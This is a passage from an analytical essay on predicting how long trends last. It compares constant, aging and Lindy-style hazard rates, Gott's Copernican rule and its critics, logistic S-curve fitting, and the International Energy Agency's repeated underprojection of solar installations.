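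The constant rate also can't hold forever. At 10% a year, a company has about a 0.005% chance of lasting a century, and among 100 million companies we would expect none to reach 200 years. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted hundreds of years, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, survived until 2006. Sixty years of data can show that a company's risk of ending doesn't rise much over a few decades, but they reveal little about the risk to a company already three centuries old.

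### States

It is less clear whether states become more likely to end as they get older. Samuel Arbesman concluded in 2011 that they don't, using the lifespans of 41 ancient empires. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and reached the same conclusion. Their average lifespan was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310 years and a median of 210. If the hazard rate were constant, the standard deviation would equal the average and the median would be about 207 years, which is close to the observed figures. A formal test found no significant difference between the data and a constant-hazard curve.

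In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states. They found instead that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. They suggest several possible reasons, including environmental damage and growing inequality. In an article on the website Resilience, they say the same pattern appeared in both databases they used.

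Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. Arbesman found an average lifespan of about 220 years. If his 41 empires had that average and a constant hazard rate, only about 24 would have ended in their first two centuries, which is too few to show reliably whether the risk was rising during that time. Ciliberti's larger sample makes his result harder to dismiss, but his test compares the data with a curve whose average comes from the same data, which makes a good match easier to get. He also points out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the hazard rate is constant.

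The studies also define a state and its end differently. Ciliberti includes only states that ruled over other territories, and he treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. According to CSER, a research center in Cambridge, one version of the data behind the Scheffer study counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A brief conquest would therefore count as the end of a state in some datasets but not in others.

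I find the evidence for aging somewhat stronger, because Scheffer and colleagues had more cases and looked directly at how the risk changed with age. But their result doesn't fit any of the three types, since a state's risk of ending rises with age in its first century but no longer does by its fifth. A forecaster who knew only the overall average would overestimate the risk to very young states and underestimate the risk to old ones.

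### A population can age too

Whether something is a single thing or a population doesn't determine how its hazard rate changes with age. A young frog is a single organism, but its risk of dying falls as it grows. Chinese emperors aged, but Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that their reigns ended at a constant rate for more than two thousand years, with a half-life of ten years.

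Populations can also age, especially if they stop replacing the members they lose. Suppose a species survives in five isolated places, and each local group has a 20% chance of dying out in any year, whatever its age. If the survivors always resettle the empty places before the next year begins, the species dies out only when all five groups fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, every year, so the species doesn't age.

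Now suppose that the groups can no longer resettle empty places. The species still has only a 0.03% chance of dying out in the first year. But it loses groups over time, so its risk rises with age even though each group's risk stays the same. If the species survives that long, its chance of dying out is 9% in the sixth year and 17% in the eleventh. The chance eventually approaches 20%, the risk for a single remaining group.

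*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates premodern states that age in another way. Each state's population grows until there are no more elite positions to fill, and the state then collapses. States that start with few people last about 500 years, but their successors start with more people and last only about 200. Only 30% of the simulated states collapse this way. Growing neighbors annex the rest, often before they have had time to collapse.

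The relationship between age and risk can also change over time. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no effect of age on insect extinctions in the stable periods before and after the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. During the crisis, older groups were much more likely to die out. The study suggests that they had adapted to conditions that no longer existed. A forecaster relying on the constant hazard rate from the earlier stable period would have misjudged which groups were in danger.

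When many designs sustain a technology trend, its risk of ending might not rise with age as long as new designs keep arriving, but it could start to rise if they stopped.

### The same trend at 7 and at 30

The choice among the three types can matter more than the average lifespan. How likely is a trend to end within two years if it is seven years old, like the growth of AI time horizons in 2026, or 30, like the fall in hard-drive prices when the floods hit Thailand?

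For the aging class, we can use the Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifespans. Its survival function is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^γ),

where s sets the timescale and γ is the shape. As Petersen, Jung and colleagues explain in *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect* (2008), a study of career lengths, the hazard rate is proportional to t^(γ − 1). It therefore rises with age if γ is above 1, stays constant if γ is 1 and falls if γ is below 1. We will use a shape of 3, so that doubling a trend's age quadruples its hazard rate, and an average lifespan of 20 years, which makes s about 22.4.

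The chance that a trend of age t ends within two years is 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). At age seven, this is

1 − e^(−(9³ − 7³)/22.4³) = 1 − e^(−0.034) = 3.4%.

For a memoryless class with the same 20-year average, the chance of ending within the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/20), or 9.5%, at any age. The Lindy rule, which the next section derives, is a Type III curve with k = 1. It puts that chance at 2/(t + 2) at age t, which gives Astral Codex Ten's figure of 22% at age seven.

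| Age of trend | Aging (Weibull) | Memoryless | Lindy rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 years | 3% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 15 years | 13% | 9.5% | 12% |
| 30 years | 40% | 9.5% | 6% |

At 15, the three classes nearly agree. At seven and at 30, the highest estimate is more than six times the lowest, and the order at 30 is the reverse of the order at seven. For a young trend, the comparison to an organism with a natural lifespan is the most reassuring of the three, although people who make it usually mean it as a warning that progress will stop. A healthy seven-year-old is unlikely to die soon because aging puts most of a person's risk of death later in life.

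The aging class is reassuring only about the near future. The seven-year-old trend has an 18% chance of lasting another 20 years in the aging class, compared with 26% under the Lindy rule and 37% in the memoryless class. The same aging curve could therefore look optimistic relative to the alternatives in a forecast for 2028 and pessimistic in a forecast for 2046.

The forecast also depends on how long trends of this kind usually last. If they last eight years on average instead of 20, a seven-year-old trend is already near the end of its normal life. The aging class then gives it a 42% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% for a memoryless class with the same average. The Lindy rule gives 22% whether the average is eight years or 20, because it uses only the trend's age. Knowing that a trend ages therefore helps little without a good estimate of how long such trends usually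 last, and that estimate has to come from past cases.

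## Forecasting from a trend's age alone

The Lindy rule needs no past cases, so a forecaster can apply it to any trend whose age they know. The best-known argument for it comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he knew little about East-West relations. But he hadn't come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of the middle half, the Wall would last another 24 years, three times its age. If he was at the end, it would last another two years and eight months, a third of its age. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would fall between those two limits, and it came down 20 years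 later.

Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which puts humanity's total lifespan between 0.2 million and 8 million years with 95% confidence. The Copernican principle is the idea that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe, and Gott extended it to the moment in time we occupy.

### The argument in steps

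The argument assumes that a process has a beginning and an end, that people can observe it only in between, and that the moment of observation is not tied to any particular stage. Under these assumptions, if the process is a years old and will last T years in total, the share of its life that has passed, r = a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

There is a 50% chance that r is below one half, in which case the process has more time ahead of it than behind it. The median time left therefore equals the age. More generally, the process will last at least x more years if T is at least a + x, which is the same as r being at most a/(a + x). Since every value of r is equally likely,

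P(at least x more years | age a) = a/(a + x).

For a 95% interval, Gott leaves out the first and last fortieths of the lifetime, so the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. A seven-year-old trend has a 78% chance (7/9) of lasting two more years, and the 95% interval for its remaining life runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the reasoning with two geysers. A walker who knows nothing about geysers reads on signs that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other 10 minutes ago. The formula gives the first geyser about one chance in 877 million of erupting within the next hour, and the second a chance of 60/70, or 86%.

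*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2006 paper by the philosophers Monton and Kierland, uses a similar story in which stopwatches show how long each geyser has been shooting. They think a visitor should be amazed if a very old eruption stopped just as the visitor arrived. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that someone without data should collect some instead of making a forecast, because for all the visitor knows, nearly every geyser in the park stops at about that age. Monton and Kierland reply that this is only one possibility among many, and that a forecaster may need an estimate before the data arrive. That seems right for the geysers, but it makes the rule a stopgap that is less useful to a forecaster who already has some data about similar cases.

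### The mean and the median

The name "Lindy's Law" comes from a 1964 article by Albert Goldman about the comedians who met at Lindy's, a New York deli. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed it for his own principle that a person's past works will continue, on average, for as long again. His principle concerns the mean time left, whereas Gott's rule concerns the median, so the two produce quite different forecasts even though they sound almost the same.

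Both versions require lifetimes to follow a Pareto distribution, a result that Ord credits to Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*. This is the Type III curve again, with α in place of k. A process of age a lasts at least x more years with probability

(a/(a + x))^α,

where a larger exponent α means that long lives are rarer. The median time left is a(2^(1/α) − 1), which equals the age only if α is 1. The mean time left is a/(α − 1), which equals the age only if α is 2. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because a few enormously long lives dominate the average. No process can satisfy both versions at once.

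For a seven-year-old trend, they compare as follows.

| Version | α | Median time left | Mean time left | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean equals age | 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% | 93% |
| Median equals age | 1 | 7 years | infinite | 22% | 74% |

Read literally, the claim that a seven-year-old trend will last "another seven years on average" implies a 40% chance that it ends within two years. Astral Codex Ten describes the rule in terms of both the mean and the median, but its figure of 22% comes from the median version. That version has an infinite mean, which Ord points out depends entirely on durations far longer than any in the data, so it is safer for estimating a median than for estimating the chance that a trend will last a very long time.

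### How ignorance produces the effect

Gott later gave a second argument, for a forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of a lifetime T. This forecaster might think a total of 1 to 10 years as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, which makes the probability density of T proportional to 1/T. The age a rules out any lifetime shorter than a. It also favors shorter lifetimes among the rest, because a process that lasts T years has a 1/T chance of being in any particular year of its life. Multiplying the initial density by this chance gives a density proportional to 1/T², which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

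Harold Jeffreys applied the same reasoning in 1939 to a traveler who arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees tram number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1, there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000.

The forecaster can also be ignorant of the hazard rate instead of the lifetime. Suppose a trend has a constant hazard rate that could, with equal probability, be anything from zero to a maximum K. Ord averages the survival curves for all these rates and gets

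S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once Kt is large, this is almost exactly 1/(Kt), so α is again 1. Only the forecast changes with age, as in the earlier example with short-lived and long-lived classes.

The forecast depends heavily on K. If K is 1 per year, a rate at which most trends would end within their first year, then a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within the next two years, as under Gott's rule. If K is 0.08, so that the average rate is the 4% a year in the AI Impacts collection, the chance is only 7%. The 22% figure therefore comes from taking extremely short-lived trends seriously at the outset, which someone who has seen the records of past trends has little reason to do.

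A mixed population produces the same mathematics even if we assume no ignorance, because its fragile members drop out first, as with the marine fossils. According to *The Median Residual Lifetime*, the median time left rises in a straight line with age in only one case, a mixture whose hazard rates follow a gamma distribution. The paper applies this result to the length of strikes.

The last mechanism is random drift. Every process starts equally robust, its robustness then drifts up and down at random, and the process ends if its robustness falls to some minimum. Old processes have probably drifted far above that minimum. Nassim Taleb, who popularized the Lindy effect, proposed this model in 2021. It gives an α of one half, so the median time left is three times the age, and a seven-year-old trend has only a 12% chance of ending within two years.

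### Things that wear out

Uncertainty can produce a Lindy effect even in things that become more fragile every year. Ord considers a hazard rate of kt^β, which rises with age if β is positive, and supposes the forecaster does not know k. If every value of k from zero to some high maximum is equally likely, long lifetimes again follow a Pareto distribution, this time with α = β + 1.

The aging class in the previous section had β = 2. With a known average lifespan of 20 years, a trend's chance of ending within two years was 3% at age seven and 40% at age 30. If k is unknown, the forecaster doesn't know how long such trends usually last. In that case α is 3, and the chance falls with age, from 53% at seven to 18% at 30. Every trend's risk of ending still rises at the same relative pace as it ages, but a trend that has reached 30 almost certainly belongs to a durable kind, and that evidence outweighs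 the effect of aging.

This only works if trends don't wear out too fast. When the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for adult humans, the time left stops growing with age. The effect also fades if the hazard rate can't fall below some minimum. Suppose that wars, floods and lost funding end at least 2% of surviving trends every year, however sound the technology. The median time left could then never exceed about 34 years, so Gott's rule would be too optimistic for any trend older than that.

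### Plays, leaders and one president

Gott tested his rule on the day his first paper appeared, May 27, 1993. He looked up the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway and asked each theater how long its show had been open. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that 40 had since closed, all within the 95% intervals his rule gave. *Marisol*, which had been open for seven days, ran for another 10, and *Cats*, open for 3,885 days, ran for another 2,663. Ord reports that two more shows had closed by 2016, also within their intervals.

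He did the same for the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. Assuming that nobody would stay in power past the age of 100, the rule was right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, with one case undecided. That is a success rate of 94.6%, almost exactly what he had predicted.

The rule could have failed these tests, but the upper end of each interval is 1,521 times the lower end. The forecast for *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years, and anyone could have guessed that a hit musical would close within that range.

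The forecasts for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, show how much a reference class can add.

| Information used | 95% interval for days left in office |
| --- | --- |
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional rules and the fates of earlier presidents | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left office after 2,795 days, so all three intervals contained the true value. The last is about half as wide as the first, and its lower limit is more than 70 times as high. Gott accepts that statistics on similar cases can give narrower ranges than his rule, and he recommends the rule mainly where no such statistics exist, as with the lifespans of other intelligent species.

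### Right half the time, and wrong about every case

A rule can have a good success rate and still be useless for individual forecasts. Suppose every trend lasts exactly 20 years and we come across many of them at random moments. Half will be in their first ten years. If we predict that each will last at least as long again, we will be right half the time, as Gott's rule says. But we will be right about every trend younger than ten and wrong about every older one. For example, the rule gives a 15-year-old trend an even chance of lasting another 15 years, when it has only five left.

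In Ord's terms, the rule is calibrated, because its stated probabilities match how often it is right overall, but it isn't accurate. He shows that the rule is calibrated for any distribution of lifespans, provided the observations are spread evenly over each life. So a high success rate among plays or leaders of all ages doesn't show that their lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, because other distributions would produce it too.

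The physicist Carlton Caves centered his criticism on this in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He argues that Gott's reasoning is sound for someone who finds a process under way and doesn't know its age. Once they learn the age, he argues, they should start with what they already believed about such lifetimes and rule out any shorter than the age. One of his examples is a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

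Meeting a trend at a random moment adds nothing to the forecast once we know its age. Suppose one 10-year trend and one 40-year trend begin every year. At any time, 10 short trends and 40 long ones are running, so a trend met at random is probably long. But of the trends that began five years ago, one is short and one is long. Long trends are four times as common among those running, but each is only a quarter as likely to be five years old, so the two effects cancel. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, find the first effect in the search for alien technology. If signals begin at a steady rate, our chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts.

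Gott's second argument includes only the effect that favors short lives. Caves calculates that when both effects are included, Gott's rule requires a prior density of 1/T² instead of 1/T. The forecaster must therefore already believe that, of all trends that reach ten years, only half reach 20 and only a tenth reach 100. The forecaster can't establish this claim about trends from the date of the visit.

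Gott replies that the 1/T prior can describe the things an observer actually encounters, so it needs no further correction. He allows that a process has a typical timescale but says he doesn't know what it is. Monton and Kierland agree that a forecaster may choose the prior this way. They add that Caves makes an assumption of his own, that processes begin evenly through time.

I think the reply works for someone who knows nothing about a process, but few technology forecasters are in that position. Caves suggests incorporating partial knowledge through a hazard rate of (1/a)(a/τ)^β, where a is the process's age and τ is a rough timescale. Setting β to 0 gives Gott's rule, and setting it to 1 gives a constant rate. He applied the formula to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, using a timescale of 60 years. Its chance of lasting another 123 years was 50% under Gott's rule,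 13% with a constant rate, and about 30% with β at one half.

### The bet on old dogs

Caves also offered Gott a bet. In late 1999 he emailed his department at the University of New Mexico to ask about pet dogs, and he had a list of 24 dogs notarized. Six were more than ten years old. For each of these six, Caves offered to bet $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. If Gott's rule was right, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall, with only an 11% chance of losing money.

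Gott declined. According to *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000), he said that his formula would apply to all 24 dogs but that Caves had chosen the six unfairly, and added, "I just don't do bets." In 2007 Gott still expected the 95% intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that Caves followed up with the owners and found that all six old dogs had died, so he would have won every bet.

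Gott's defense is correct about the whole group, since a random dog is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. But it gives up applying the rule to an individual of known age, which is the use that makes the rule interesting. If dogs' lifetimes followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the bet would have been fair for old dogs too. It was a bad bet because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. A forecaster who asks about one trend of known age is in the same position as Caves, who was looking at a particular dog, and can't use an average over all ages.

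### When people notice a trend

Gott says not to use the rule at a wedding, because guests come to see the marriage begin. Technology trends may have a similar problem, because nobody can recognize a trend until there are several measurements, and most people take notice only when the results become impressive.

If people notice a trend only in the second half of its life, the share of that life already past is equally likely to be anything from one half to 1. The median time left then falls from the trend's current age to a third of that age, and a seven-year-old trend's chance of ending within two years doubles from 22% to 44%. The bias toward noticing trends late could be even larger for exponential trends. If interest is proportional to a quantity that doubles every year, about half of all the interest in a 20-year trend comes in its final year.

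The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If many more trends begin now than in the past, most current trends will be young, just as a growing population has many children. Their youth then reflects the recent boom, so the rule would underestimate how long they will last. Researchers may also announce a trend early, hoping it will matter later. Without records of when people first asked about past trends, a forecaster can't tell which bias is larger and has no good reason to assume they cancel out.

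It can also be unclear which process's age to use. In *Against the Copernicans*, Brian Weatherson (2007) imagines two plays. If they have been running for 30 weeks and 10 weeks, the rule gives the newer play a 50% chance of running for another 10 weeks. But the plays have also been running *together* for 10 weeks, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both will run for another 10. These probabilities can both be right only if the older play is certain to last another 10 weeks whenever the newer one does, which is absurd.

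Some commenters replied that the rule applies to each play but not to the pair. That is reasonable for plays, but a technology trend is often a combination of other trends. If computing has been getting cheaper for 30 years and spending on it has been rising for ten, a trend that depends on both could be 30 years old or ten. A forecaster who uses only age still has to decide what to measure the age of, which brings back much of the reference class problem.

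### What would show that trends follow a Pareto distribution?

The direct test is to count how many trends of each age last to twice that age. Under Gott's rule, half of those that reach 10 years should reach 20, half of those that reach 20 should reach 40, and so on. The other two columns use the memoryless and aging classes from the previous section, both with an average lifespan of 20 years.

| Share of trends that last | Median version (α = 1) | Mean version (α = 2) | Memoryless | Aging |
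| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from 10 years to 20 | 50% | 25% | 61% | 54% |
| from 20 years to 40 | 50% | 25% | 37% | 1% |
| from 40 years to 80 | 50% | 25% | 14% | almost none |

The first row barely separates Gott's rule from the memoryless and aging classes, so a collection of trends that lasted ten or 20 years can't show which one fits. In the second row, a handful of cases is enough to separate aging from the rest. But distinguishing 50% from 37% with reasonable confidence would take about 55 trends that had reached 20 years, and the AI Impacts collection has only 23 periods of progress of any length. The comparison in the third row takes fewer trends, but they must have had the chance to run for 80 years.

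A match across all technologies could result from mixing durable and fragile kinds, so the same test would also have to succeed within narrower classes.

How a historian gathers the cases can also change the answer. If the historian lists every trend that was running in 1950 and records how long each lasted from start to finish, long trends will be overrepresented, because a trend's chance of being on the list is proportional to its length. If the true exponent were 2, the trends on the list would appear to have an exponent of 1. The historian would then conclude that a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years, when the correct figure is 40%. To avoid this, the historian would have to list trends by when they began, including the short ones that almost nobody remembers.

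## The technology as a single S-curve

The Lindy rule suggests that an old trend will last, but a rival view suggests that it is close to its end. In this view, a technology has a life cycle, and its performance follows an S-curve. Inventors produce a crude first version, engineers improve it quickly once they understand it, and progress then slows as performance approaches a ceiling that more effort can't raise. The forecaster has to judge how far along the curve the technology is.

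### From populations to products

The curve comes from the study of populations. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst developed it in 1838 to reflect the common-sense observation, as Cusset (1991), in *Les modeles sigmoides en biologie vegetale*, puts it, that populations cannot keep growing indefinitely. His logistic equation has the solution

y(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

As before, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate, while t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/k years, which is 22 years if k is 0.2, or about 20% a year. The curve is symmetrical, so the slowdown mirrors the take-off.

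In 1920 the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed arrived at the same curve independently and fitted it to United States censuses from 1790 to 1910. Their fit put the inflection point in 1914 and the ceiling at 197 million people. Its forecasts were accurate for three decades, but that did not show whether the ceiling was right. The curve gives 149 million for 1950, when the census counted 151 million, but 168 million for 1970, when the census counted 203 million. By 2020 the population was 331 million.

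John Fisher and Robert Pry, of General Electric, brought the logistic curve to technology in 1971 with a model of how one product replaces another, as detergent replaced soap. They assumed that the new product's share of the market, f, grows in percentage terms at a rate proportional to the share the old product still holds. This gives

f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀)),

which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The model fitted all 17 substitutions they examined. It also has an advantage over Pearl and Reed's, because a market share can't exceed 100% and the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the ceiling.

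Richard Foster, a director of the consultancy McKinsey, popularized the technology life cycle among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had put into it, and advised them to find its limit and switch to a successor before reaching it. Because his horizontal axis shows effort rather than time, the same technology could level off in ten years or in forty, depending on how fast companies invest in it.

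### Whose limit is it?

Forecasting from an S-curve requires three premises: growth has a limit, the limit belongs to the technology in question, and we can locate it from the data so far. We can accept the first, but the other two are much less secure.

Modis had fitted more than 15,000 S-curves when he wrote *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), which restricts the method to a well-defined "species" that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He thinks an S-curve suits the Soviet Union better than the United States, because the United States took 150 years to take shape and kept absorbing new people. That may also explain Pearl and Reed's failure, since their ceiling reflected the country's farms, medicine and immigration in the nineteenth century.

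Technology trends often have the same problem. The airspeed record, for example, was set with several kinds of engine, each with its own limit. Even a single technology can have a ceiling that moves. When solar panels were expensive, they could compete only where governments subsidized them or where there was no grid. As they became cheaper, they made sense in more places, so the ceiling rose along with the curve.

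Some people object that a competitor might launch a powerful new product. Modis replies that if competitors did so many times during the period covered by the data, the curve already includes the effect of such launches. This is a fair point about small improvements. But the ceiling then applies to the whole series of products, so the forecaster can no longer work it out by studying the product now on sale.

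The choice of data raises a similar difficulty. Modis fits one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue since the company began. The first levels off and stays there, while the second implies that quarterly revenue will rise and then fall back toward zero. He says the choice between them depends on whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon or here to stay, which is close to what a forecaster would want to learn from the curve.

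### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

The S-curves compared earlier all had the same initial growth rate. A forecaster fitting a curve to real data also has to estimate the growth rate, which makes the ceiling even harder to find. In the example below, the curve with a ceiling of 100 starts at 1.00 with a growth rate of 50% a year, and the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 starts at 1.02 with a growth rate of 48%.

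| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 6.95 | 6.92 |
| 5 | 10.96 | 11.13 |
| 8 | 36 | 45 |
| 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 15 | 95 | 578 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 938 |

For the first six measurements, the curves are never more than 2% apart. If each measurement could be off by 5%, both curves fit equally well, and a forecaster in year five couldn't tell whether the quantity will level off at 100 or at 1,000. By year eight the gap is wide enough to notice, but the lower curve is then more than a third of the way to its ceiling.

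The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − y/L), so the only sign of a ceiling is a gradual fall in that rate. In year five, the two curves are growing at 44.5% and 47.5% a year, a difference of three percentage points. But if two successive measurements each have an error of about 5%, the growth rate calculated from them has an error of about seven points. More measurements help, but slowly, because the early ones contain almost no information about L.

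Verhulst ran into this himself. He used three estimates of Belgium's population, 3.627 million in 1815, 4.247 million in 1830 and 4.801 million in 1845. Three equally spaced points determine a logistic curve exactly, and if we call them P₀, P₁ and P₂, the ceiling is

L = P₁(P₀P₁ + P₁P₂ − 2P₀P₂)/(P₁² − P₀P₂).

This gives a ceiling of 6.6 million. If the true 1845 figure was 1% higher, the ceiling becomes 7.8 million. At 2% higher it is 10.5 million, and at 3% higher it is 22 million. The denominator is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. In 1847 Verhulst tried a different equation, which gave a ceiling of 9.4 million, but nearly 12 million people live in Belgium today.

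*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to examine how much of the curve a forecaster needs. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.

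This is a respectable result for a trend that has passed its inflection point. It is less useful before then because, without knowing the ceiling, nobody can tell whether the data cover half the curve. The simulated data also came from true S-curves, which real trends may not follow. Modis adds that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. He makes several fits and keeps the highest reasonable answer, yet his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though this was within his margin of error, as he notes. Crozier is more pessimistic in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*. She generated noisy data from a known S-curve and recovered the right curve only when the data began to level off.

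### A bend that isn't a ceiling

A visible slowdown can also mislead. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, where the government closed schools on March 11, 2020, and imposed a lockdown three days later. They added a category for people confined at home to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to the cases reported up to March 29, by which time the curve was clearly bending.

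The fitted model matched the past well but was compatible with opposite futures. In 26% of the simulated outcomes, the lockdown was strong enough to make cases peak and decline. In the other 74%, cases kept rising exponentially, but at a lower rate. Cases actually peaked around April 18. That doesn't show that the 26% estimate was wrong, especially as the government tightened the lockdown on March 30, which may have changed the outcome.

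Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the range of possible futures was still wide. Even after the real peak, their estimate of when cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

A logistic curve can't represent growth that slows to a lower exponential rate, so a forecaster who fits one will interpret any slowdown as an approaching ceiling. Growth in DRAM capacity, for example, slowed in 1998 and then continued at a steady rate for several years. Someone who fitted an S-curve in 2000 could easily have predicted a plateau.

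### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook*, which for years projected far too little solar power. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, became known for a chart that plots each edition's projection against what happened. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post by one of his colleagues, the agency's main scenario kept annual installations at about their current level. When installations rose, the next edition started from the new figure and again projected little change.

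Constant annual additions make total capacity grow in a straight line, as an S-curve does around its inflection point. Each edition therefore implied that solar power was reaching its inflection point at about the time of publication.

The errors were large. In early 2016, the IEA projected that the world would add just 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, according to the news site Pulse. *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018) reports that two years later, the agency's baseline scenario had annual additions declining steadily to 90 GW by 2035. The table gives the actual additions. Figures up to 2024 are rounded from those of the industry association SolarPower Europe.

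| Year | Solar capacity added worldwide (GW) |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | 50 |
| 2016 | 75 |
| 2017 | 100 |
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 | 115 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 170 |
| 2022 | 240 |
| 2023 | 450 |
| 2024 | 600 |
| 2025 | 664 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 556 |

The world added 13 times as much in 2025 as the 2016 projection had estimated. The agency did revise its views, and its forecast of renewable additions for 2021 rose by nearly 40% in a single year, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

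The IEA responds that its scenarios show what would follow from particular policies and aren't forecasts. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes a critic who complains that this lets the agency explain away any error. The defense has some force, because governments did strengthen their support for solar power after many of the projections came out. But scenarios that err in the same direction for more than a decade are a poor guide to the future, even if they aren't meant as forecasts. A study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarizes, found that the agency's figures for total energy demand were largely accurate, so it wasn't bad at projections in general.

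The agency made its projections with a large simulation of energy markets and didn't fit S-curves to past installations. Its record is therefore evidence against assuming that fast growth must soon level off, and only indirectly against curve fitting.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the solar projections second in a "hall of fame" of misidentified S-curves, ahead of United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off. It is wrong, though, that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Additions barely changed in 2018 and almost doubled in 2023. Growth averaged about 30% a year from 2015 to 2025, but a forecast extrapolated from any one year could have been far too high or far too low. The hall of fame also includes only ceilings that were predicted too early, so it leaves out trends, like processor clock speed, that stopped when forecasters expected them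 to continue.

Then, in 2026, solar additions did fall. The record 664 GW added in 2025 had taken total capacity above 3,000 GW, according to *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* (Casey, 2026). On November 30, 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF cut its forecast for the year from 649 GW to 556 GW, its third downgrade that year. *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026) attributes most of the cut to China, where BloombergNEF expects 243 GW, down from 383 GW in 2025. Chinese developers used to receive fixed payments for their electricity and must now compete in auctions. Several regions also have more solar power at midday than they can use.

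If the figures for the two years are comparable, additions fell by about 16%. *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* (Kizhakedath, 2026) calls the expected drop the first in over two decades, whereas *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) calls it the first since 2018. The two articles probably differ on whether additions fell in 2018, when China cut its subsidies and additions were nearly flat. Growth then resumed, and GlobalData's analysts, whose forecast Power Technology published, expect it to resume again from 2027.

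The IEA is less optimistic. It expects 3,600 GW of new capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If that covers six full years, it averages 600 GW a year, which is another forecast of flat annual additions.

This time the flat line may be right. Total capacity grew by about 28% in 2025 and will grow by about 18% in 2026 if BloombergNEF is correct. If additions then stay near 600 GW, the growth rate will keep falling and the old trend will have ended. One bad year can't establish that. Even if the trend has ended, the 2016 projection was wrong about the level by a factor of more than ten and about the timing by about a decade. A curve fitted to installations up to 2025 also could not have predicted that China would change how it pays for electricity.

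### Limits to life expectancy

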